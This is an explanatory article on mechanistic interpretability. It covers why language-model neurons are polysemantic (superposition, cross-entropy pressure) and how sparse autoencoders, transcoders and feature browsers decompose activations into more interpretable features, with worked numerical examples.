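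A neuron can respond to different-looking inputs without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Those neurons still have one meaning because both inputs are dog heads.

The number of polysemantic neurons is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as one concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Some of those patterns may have been related. Elhage and colleagues thought clean matches between neurons and concepts were rare in large language models.

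### Superposition

Olah and colleagues saw an early sign of superposition in how InceptionV1 handles cars. One layer contains the car detector shown in Microscope's launch post, but the next layer has no car detector. There, cars activate several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing wasn't a failure to distinguish them. They suggested that the mixing saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

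A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in such a layer typically overlap by only about 0.04 (1/√512), where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If each concept has its own direction, the layer can therefore represent far more than 512 concepts. But the overlap causes interference, so when one concept is present, others seem to be slightly present too.

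To find out when a network would accept that price, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. Each network received a list of concept strengths, *x*, compressed it into a shorter list, *h*, and tried to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one concept's direction, and *b* is a list of constants that the network also learns. In one experiment there were five concepts of differing importance, and *h* had only two numbers. The result depended on how often each concept was absent:

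- When the concepts were almost always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

An even smaller case shows why rare concepts are easier to pack together. Suppose a network has only one number to store two concepts, each either present or absent. It could use the number for one concept and ignore the other, or it could store the first as +1 and the second as −1. When only one concept is present, the network recovers it correctly, because the other concept's reading is negative and ReLU turns it into zero. When both are present, they cancel out and the network misses both, but this seldom happens if the concepts are rare.

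If two concepts each appear independently in 1% of inputs, ignoring one of them causes errors on 1% of inputs, while representing both with the same number causes errors only when they appear together, on 0.01% of inputs. If each appears in 90% of inputs, sharing the number loses both concepts on 81% of inputs, which is worse than losing one concept on 90%.

Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing a concept and the cost of interference. For a network without ReLU, the loss (the error that training reduces) is roughly

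loss ≈ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of concept *i* and ‖*W*ᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more concepts, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without ReLU, it never pays to represent more concepts than there are dimensions.

ReLU removes some of the interference. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, a concept at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the positive ones. The constant also lowers the concept's own reading to 0.69, but that reading still shows which concept is present. This works well only if concepts rarely occur together, because their interference would otherwise add up.

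In these experiments, small changes in how rare or important a concept was could abruptly switch the network between ignoring it, storing it in superposition, and giving it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues think this explains why some neurons are monosemantic and others are not. They also point out that an MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which puts some pressure on concepts to line up with individual neurons. There is no such pressure for concepts to line up with the coordinates of a token's vector between layers.

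Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. Superposition is still the standard account of polysemantic neurons, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026) present it that way in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1), and C has (0.71, 0.71). The neurons' activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept.

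| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A at strength 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B at strength 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C at strength 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A and B, both at strength 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Neuron 1 responds to both A and C, and neuron 2 to both B and C. Suppose that no concept goes above strength 10, and that a large collection of text contains many strong examples of each. C never raises neuron 1 above 7.1, so examples of A fill the top of its page. Examples of B likewise fill the top of neuron 2's page. Someone who read both pages would learn about A and B but not that the layer also represents C.

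Activations on new text are ambiguous too. If neuron 1's activation is 5, the text might contain A at strength 5 or C at about 7. Checking neuron 2 helps, because its activation should be 0 for A alone and 5 for C alone. But even the full activation vector is sometimes ambiguous, since the last two rows of the table are identical. If concepts are rare, C alone is a better guess than A and B together, and sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption to separate concepts.

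With only two neurons, C has to overlap heavily with A and B. A wider layer allows smaller overlaps, but a concept's direction may then involve dozens of neurons, each of which also contributes to many other concepts.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train language models without superposition. They trained the models to activate few neurons at a time, and in the extreme case allowed only one. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

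They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Suppose every text is a recipe, a contract, a poem or a match report, all four kinds are equally common, and each kind has its own correct next word. Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word.

If the neuron is on only for recipes, the model predicts the next word of a recipe with certainty, at a loss of 0. For the other three quarters of the texts, it has to give each of the three remaining words a probability of 1/3. The average loss is

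(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × ln 3) ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both recipes and contracts, the model always has two words to choose from, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The average loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings therefore gives better predictions. Recipes and contracts don't need to have anything in common, because any pair of text types would give the same result.

Bricken and colleagues argue that the same pressure exists in larger networks. If only one neuron can be active at a time, there is a similar trade-off between having each neuron cover one concept exactly and having it cover several roughly. They conclude that cross-entropy training would generally favor polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Ordinary models have many neurons active at once, so the example does not show how much of their polysemanticity comes from this pressure.

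The result also depends on the loss function. With squared error, both arrangements in the example would have a loss of 0.5, so training would not favor the neuron with two meanings. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues hoped their units would avoid the problem.

Whether the meanings can be separated depends on the cause. In superposition, each concept has its own direction, so a better choice of unit might recover it. In the one-neuron example, the activation is identical for recipes and contracts, so no choice of unit could tell them apart from that activation alone.

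### What a reader can miss

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence of how this affects neuron pages. It uses sparse probing, which tests how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. A researcher labels texts by whether they contain the concept, then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations of at most *k* neurons in one layer. If *k* = 1 is enough, a single neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the classifier needs several neurons, the concept may be spread across them. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

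In one set of tests, Gurnee and colleagues used 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They looked for neurons that were active on the whole phrase but not when either word was paired with a different one, and found many that separated the two cases almost perfectly. It would have been easy to label any of these as the neuron for its phrase. But when the researchers tested them on a much wider range of text, the neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

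Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but its top-activating examples gave little hint of this. In a collection of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples showed the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" ("beauty"). A reader of that list would probably think the neuron detects a piece of German vocabulary.

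This is how concept C disappeared from both pages in the two-neuron example. A longer list would help only if it reached the weaker meanings. Samples from lower activation ranges work better, but they may also miss a rare concept.

#### The interpretability illusion

A different collection of text can also reveal meanings that the first one missed, as with the BERT unit that seemed to detect song meanings in one collection and historical events in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

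Polysemanticity is only one possible cause of this illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their test with random directions in place of single units. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 20 of 25 units. A convincing list of examples was therefore no evidence that a unit had any special role in the model.

They traced much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupied regions different enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. A direction can therefore have one group of similar sentences at its far end in Wikipedia and an unrelated group in novels, even if it represents neither topic.

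Unusual sentences made the lists even less informative. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the units' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers were not the main cause.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for meanings that held across collections. For each word and unit, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some of BERT's directions seem to have a consistent meaning, but a reader who used one collection would usually have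 found a pattern that failed in at least one of the others.

These figures may not apply to MLP neurons, because the coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector are less likely than those neurons to line up with concepts. It is unsurprising, then, that the coordinates did no better than random directions. The advice to check more than one collection also applies to neurons.

#### Concepts without a page

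Superposition also makes it hard to start from a concept and find where the model represents it. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B that were active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present. Each neuron also responded to other inputs, some more strongly than to "social security". But those inputs differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

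Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. It also illustrates why browsing fails. The phrase might not appear among the top examples on any of the three pages, and a reader who found it would have no reason to add those three neurons together. The researchers found the combination because they already knew which phrase to look for.

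Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect signs of superposition across whole layers. In toy models, neurons in superposition tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, which filter out interference. They saw this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They think these layers combine tokens into words and phrases. Superposition would suit this task because there are many possible phrases, but only one of a given length can end at any token.

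However, a concept that takes several neurons to detect is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, whom a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Each neuron would have a single clear meaning, but a sparse probe would still need all three, just as it would with three polysemantic neurons. Readers could understand each neuron's page separately and combine the meanings.

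#### Ambiguous activations and connections

A single activation is hard to interpret if the neuron has several meanings. When neuron 111 is active, the cause might be "prime factors", "International Coven" or something else. The strength of the activation doesn't show which, because other inputs can activate a neuron more than the phrase the reader is interested in. Weak activations are even harder to interpret, because they may be a faint sign of the neuron's main concept, a strong sign of a concept to which it contributes only a little, or interference from something unrelated. Researchers later found that strong activations were easier to interpret in recent models.

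Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to understand how one neuron affects another. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts. The model may use some of these, while others may be side effects of sharing neurons. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still treats such side effects as a central obstacle to understanding a model's connections in general, not just its behaviour on one example.

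### Neurons that seemed to have one meaning

Some neurons were easier to read. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that models would dedicate whole neurons to the general context of a text, such as its language, because this information is useful at almost every token and interference would be harmful. They found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seemed to respond only to French, to patent documents or to code in the programming language Go.

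The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not on the same word in other programming languages. This suggests that such neurons help the model work out which sense of a token applies. To check whether the model used them, the researchers set each neuron's activation to zero everywhere. Predictions became significantly worse in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. Turning off one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has more than 40 times as many neurons.

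These tests give much better evidence than a list of examples, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments. These could be exceptions or signs that the neurons represent slightly different concepts. A search through billions of tokens could also miss a very rare second meaning.

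Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were so rare among the other tokens in the test that they hardly affected the score. The neuron probably responds to titles and headings in general, which is a reasonable single concept but broader than the one the probe suggested.

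Increasing model size had mixed effects on how neurons represented concepts. On average, probes needed fewer neurons to detect a concept as models grew, and some facts and contexts had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. The results for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that a larger model may divide a broad concept among several narrower neurons. Instead of one neuron for words in capitals, it might have separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts.

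Some neurons were clean, which weakened the case against browsing them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later reopened the question by reporting that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In 2023, though, a reader who opened a page at random could not easily tell a clean neuron from one that only looked clean.

### Training models to have cleaner neurons

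Before turning to sparse autoencoders, Anthropic tried to make the neurons themselves easier to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP block with a new one called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work, gives the formula as

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of the neurons' weighted sums. Softmax turns this list into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the highest values much larger shares. Each neuron's activation is its weighted sum multiplied by its share.

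This discourages a network from spreading a concept over many neurons, because a concept with its own neuron produces a much stronger signal. In a layer of four neurons, if a concept produces the sums (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is about 0.95 and its activation is 3.79. If the concept instead produces (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each neuron has a share of 0.25 and an activation of only 0.5.

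The change seemed to work. *Softmax Linear Units* reports that people could quickly match a substantially larger fraction of neurons to an understandable concept, phrase or category, in randomised tests where they did not know which model a neuron came from. The modified models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

However, the researchers suspected that the models still represented many other concepts that did not line up with neurons. These concepts seemed essential to the models' performance and were arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. They could be almost invisible in the SoLU activations, so readers using a browser for such a model might find its pages clearer but wrongly believe they had seen everything. The blinded tests could not detect this because they measured how understandable individual neurons looked, not how much of the model those neurons explained.

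In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. By then, the failed attempts to train models with only one active neuron at a time had convinced his team that changing the network's design would not be enough. Bricken and colleagues instead left the trained model unchanged and looked for new units in its activations.

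## How does a sparse autoencoder turn neurons into features?

A sparse autoencoder learns to approximate a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction belongs to one dictionary feature, and the feature's activation is that direction's weight in the sum. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels to keep the sum close to the original vector while using few features at once.

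### The equations

Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where

- *x* is the activation vector at one token
- *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a vector of length 1 with one number for each neuron
- *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of feature *i* at that token, which is zero or positive
- *b* is a learned vector that is the same for every token.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates the features' activations:

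*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)

*W*ₑ holds one row of weights and *b*ₑ holds one constant for each feature. A feature therefore works much like a simple neuron, applying ReLU to a weighted sum, except that its inputs are the activations of the model's neurons. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation and adds everything up to get the reconstruction *x̂*.

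Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to reduce

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the features' activations, weighted by λ. The directions must have length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

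The loss does not include the language model's output, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked separately how features affected the model's predictions.

### Separating three concepts in two neurons

The two-neuron example from the previous section shows what the penalty does. Concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the autoencoder has already learned these directions, *b* is zero, and the two neurons' activations are (0.71, 0.71). The features' activations must then satisfy

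*f*_A + 0.71 *f*_C = 0.71

*f*_B + 0.71 *f*_C = 0.71

With two equations and three unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions. Three of them are:

| Reading | *f*_A | *f*_B | *f*_C | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.42 |

All three reproduce the activation vector, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lowest for C alone.

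The encoder has to reach this answer with one weighted sum per feature. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two neurons' activations, these formulas work:

*f*_A = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*f*_B = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*f*_C = ReLU(2.41(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1))

| Concepts present | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *f*_A | *f*_B | *f*_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B at strength 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
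| C at strength 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B, both at strength 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Feature A stays off when C is present because the two neurons' activations cancel out. Feature C stays off when only A or B is present because the activations then add up to no more than 1. These formulas suit concepts at full strength. If C has a strength of 0.8, *f*_C is only about 0.32, and if C's strength is below about 0.71, *f*_C is zero.

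In the last row, the autoencoder wrongly outputs C when only A and B are present. Its reconstruction is perfect, so the error term doesn't reflect the mistake. If A stood for French, B for legal text and C for chess, the page for C could include French contracts among the chess games. This can also happen when A and B have different strengths. With A at 1 and B at 0.5, representing the activations as A at 0.5 and C at 0.71 gives the lowest penalty.

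How often such mistakes occur depends on the text. C alone is usually right when the concepts are rare and unrelated, but it may usually be wrong if most of the legal texts are in French. Sparsity is therefore an assumption that researchers build into the autoencoder, so a sparse result does not show that the model's own concepts are sparse.

The assumption can also affect which directions the autoencoder learns. Even if the model had no concept C, a direction for "French legal text" would lower the penalty whenever A and B appeared together. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility when they found separate features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. One feature for each combination is sparser than a feature for "the" plus a feature for the subject, and they thought their penalty might be favoring combinations too strongly. But they suspected that the model really represented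 some of these combinations, because that would let it predict the nouns that follow "the" in physics more precisely.

### Earlier and parallel work

The underlying idea, sparse dictionary learning, is much older than language models. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 how to learn a dictionary of directions from unlabeled data. Olshausen later applied the idea to BERT with Yun, Chen and colleagues in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned a single dictionary for the outputs of all BERT's layers, after finding that individual coordinates of those outputs were not meaningful. They also built a website for exploring the results, two years before most browsers switched to dictionary features.

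One feature responded to the word "left". In the earliest layer, the examples that activated it most used the word in several senses, but by layer 4 they all used it as a verb, as in "he left the house". On its own, the feature's activation in layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

Yun and colleagues used an iterative search, rather than an autoencoder, to find the best combination of features for each vector. This is slower than an encoder's single step but can find better solutions. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods and chose an autoencoder partly because it could handle far more data. They also worried that a powerful search might find information in the activations that the model itself could not access. An encoder is similar to an MLP block, so the information it can extract should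 be closer to what the model can access.

In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find the right directions in artificial activations. They made each activation by adding together a few directions from a known set, which had twice as many directions as dimensions. To their surprise, this simple method recovered the original directions almost completely.

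On artificial data, the autoencoder recovered the original directions only when the sparsity penalty fell within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. If the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well and still learn the wrong directions. A dictionary could be up to eight times larger than necessary and still recover nearly all the originals. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had made the artificial data sparse, so the test shows that the method works when its central assumption is true. On a small language model, the results looked different enough that the researchers could not tell whether they had found its real features.

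Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on this work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published in September 2023, a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues' paper. They studied two Pythia models and used nearly the same loss. The main difference was that their encoder used each feature's direction as its weights. In the two-neuron example, that would make feature A respond to C as well, because their directions overlap. An encoder with separate weights can avoid this by subtracting the second neuron. Bricken and colleagues found that their encoder learned such adjustments to distinguish similar features, and Cunningham and colleagues noticed that sharing the weights sometimes hurt performance on MLP activations.

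### Training on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block. A small model probably has fewer concepts to find, and having only one layer makes it easy to calculate how each feature affects the output. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, then ran it on 40 million texts and saved the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each. They trained the autoencoders on about 8 billion of these vectors. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

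"Towards Monosemanticity" describes dictionaries of many sizes, all trained on the same 512 neurons. The smallest had 512 features and the largest had 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. Most of the analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 features. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point to check whether similar features appeared there.

Most features did not reproduce a single neuron. When Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, a single neuron accounted well for the directions of only 4% of features. Another 4% required between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92% required more than ten.

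### Dead features

During training, some features stop activating on any input. If a feature's weighted sum is negative for every input, ReLU always outputs zero, so small changes to the feature's weights don't affect the loss. Those weights therefore get no gradient that could make the feature useful again.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points during training, they looked for features that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They then:

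1. measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activation vectors
2. picked one of these vectors for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss
3. pointed the dead feature in the direction of that vector
4. gave the feature small encoder weights in the same direction, so that it would fire only weakly at first.

A vector with twice the loss was four times as likely to be picked, which directed the restarted features towards activations the dictionary represented badly.

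Resampling left a second group of features that were almost dead. In one dictionary, they fired on roughly one token in ten million. Hardly any were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues thought they came from the training process and did not reflect anything in the transformer.

Dead features can be a much worse problem in large dictionaries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of features died without preventive measures. To prevent this, they started with encoder weights that matched the features' directions and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. With these changes, only 7% of the features died in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

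Conjecture had hoped to use dead features to find the right size for a dictionary, because in its artificial data they appeared mainly when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. But Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead features also depended on choices such as the learning rate and the length of training. A dictionary with many dead features may therefore be badly trained rather than too large.

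### TopK and JumpReLU

The original sparsity penalty also pushes the activations of active features below their correct values. Suppose a feature's activation should be 1. If the autoencoder sets it to *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at 0.95. Newer designs avoid this by determining which features are active separately from how active they are.

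Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. Their loss needs no sparsity penalty because *k* fixes the number of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each feature a threshold θ that it learns during training:

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Their penalty counts the active features and ignores how strong they are.

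In the two-neuron example, suppose the encoder uses the features' directions as its weights, and only A is present, at strength 1. The weighted sums are then 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.71 for C.

| Method | *f*_A | *f*_B | *f*_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with no constant | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| ReLU after subtracting 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with *k* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

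ReLU either lets in the false signal from C or weakens A, whereas the other two methods remove C and leave A intact. But neither of them corrects the earlier mistake. If A and B are both present at strength 0.71, C has the largest weighted sum, so both methods keep only C.

A drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated the text. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a training batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU also lets the number vary, but researchers can't set the average directly and may need several training runs to get the one they want.

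Comparisons of JumpReLU and TopK have given different results. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same level of sparsity. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU had a larger reconstruction error than TopK despite using more features per token, and 41.2% of its features were dead, compared with about 3% for TopK. However, that study trained a more complicated dictionary that covers all layers at once, and it found JumpReLU very sensitive to the weight of its penalty. The result may therefore reflect how hard JumpReLU is to tune in that setting more than which method is better in general.

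### Where a dictionary can be trained

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on neurons' activations, but the same method works on any vector inside a model. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used the residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer for each token. Gao and colleagues did the same for GPT-4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention and of MLP blocks. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released dictionaries for every layer and its main parts in five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

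The choice of activations affects what a feature's page can show. A feature of the MLP activations is a combination of neurons, so researchers can compare it directly with those neurons. A feature of the residual stream may combine information from attention and several MLP blocks, and the residual stream has no matching set of MLP neurons to compare it with.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It reads the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the vector that comes out. In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the loss is

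loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is the block's input, MLP(*x*) is its real output and TC(*x*) is the transcoder's prediction. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation and can take the MLP block's place.

This makes it easier to study how features affect each other. Suppose a researcher has one set of autoencoder features before an MLP block and another set after it. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so it can change from one text to the next. With transcoders in two different layers, the direct effect at a given token is

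(activation of the earlier feature) × (its output direction · the later feature's encoder weights)

The second part is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 3, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's weighted sum. Effects that pass through attention need a separate calculation.

Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to find which tokens a feature responds to without looking at any example texts. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests that it detects Eastern European surnames. This method avoids having a few extreme examples hide the rest. However, it covers only the direct effect of single tokens, so it is less useful for features that depend on context.

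A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the outputs of its own MLP block and all later ones, so one feature can represent something that would otherwise appear separately in several layers. But the connections describe the transcoder's imitation of the model, which may differ from the original. Even the best version that Zhuo and colleagues tested left about 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained.

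### Choosing the number of units

The model's design fixes the number of neurons in a neuron browser, but the makers of a dictionary browser, or their suppliers, choose the number of features. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* offers dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features for the same model, with targets for the number of active features per token that range from 10–20 to 60–150. Google recommends one of the two middle sizes for most purposes. Besides adding pages to the browser, a larger dictionary may divide one feature into several narrower ones.

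Better reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is the right size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but reveal nothing about how the model organises its concepts. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of a dictionary's quality, and instead judged theirs by reconstruction error, how often the features fired, tests on artificial data, and whether the features made sense to people.

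## What changed on the page when browsers moved to dictionary features?

Anthropic's 2023 browser switched from neurons to dictionary features and also changed the page layout. Each page showed examples from weak to strong activation, the feature's effect on the model's output, and its relation to individual neurons. Neuronpedia adopted much of this layout for other models, and let readers test features on their own text and use them to steer a model. Nearly all of these additions also work for neurons, so part of the improvement came from better pages rather than from the switch to features.

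### One page in Anthropic's browser

Bricken and colleagues published pages for the features of 90 dictionaries. The page for their Arabic script feature is a good example because they also analysed that feature in detail.

The page shows examples from several intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation. In interval 5, for instance, activations are about half as strong as in interval 0, at the top. Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples.

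Suppose a unit is weakly active on 9,900 tokens and strongly active on 100, and its page has room for twenty examples.

| How the page picks examples | Strong examples | Weak examples |
|---|---|---|
| The twenty highest | 20 | 0 |
| Twenty at random | usually 0 | usually 20 |
| Ten from each half of the range | 10 | 10 |

Only the third method reliably shows both kinds of example, but it hides that weak activations are 99 times as common. A histogram shows this by counting the tokens at each level of activation.

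For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues also coloured the histogram by whether each token was in Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. A simple program can recognise Arabic script because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that numbers characters. They had no such program for most features, including one that responds to text about fantasy games, so readers have to judge from the examples whether weak activations fit the feature's apparent meaning.

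#### Effects on the output

The page also lists the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. To estimate a feature's effect on the logits, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the MLP block's output weights and then by the matrix that produces the logits, which gives one number per token. If a token's number is 0.4 and the feature's activation is 5, the feature adds about 2 to that token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 7.

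The Arabic feature had values near zero on most tokens. A small, separate group of tokens had much higher values. These were Arabic characters and the fragments that the model splits many of them into.

This calculation could overstate the feature's importance, for example if the feature were active only where something else made Arabic tokens very unlikely. The browser therefore also shows what happens when the feature is turned off. The researchers ran a text through the model as far as the MLP activations, subtracted the feature's direction multiplied by its activation at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. The page underlines a token in blue if the feature helped the model predict it and in red if the feature made the prediction worse.

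In a short Arabic text, turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script but better at predicting a full stop, which many scripts share. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

The underlines can also explain activations that look like mistakes. A feature for DNA sequences was active at the end of "5'-", which often comes just before a sequence but is not part of it. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so the activation was useful.

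#### Relation to neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons by measuring how much each neuron contributes to a feature's direction and how closely each neuron's activation follows the feature's. They found the second method more reliable, possibly because some neurons have much larger activations than others.

The three neurons with the largest weights in the Arabic feature's direction all had negative weights, so higher activations in those neurons count against the feature. The neuron most correlated with the Arabic feature was also the neuron most correlated with a Hebrew feature, although the Hebrew correlation was only 0.1.

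The researchers also searched every neuron's top twenty examples for Arabic script. They found one neuron with a single Arabic example, alongside eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic.

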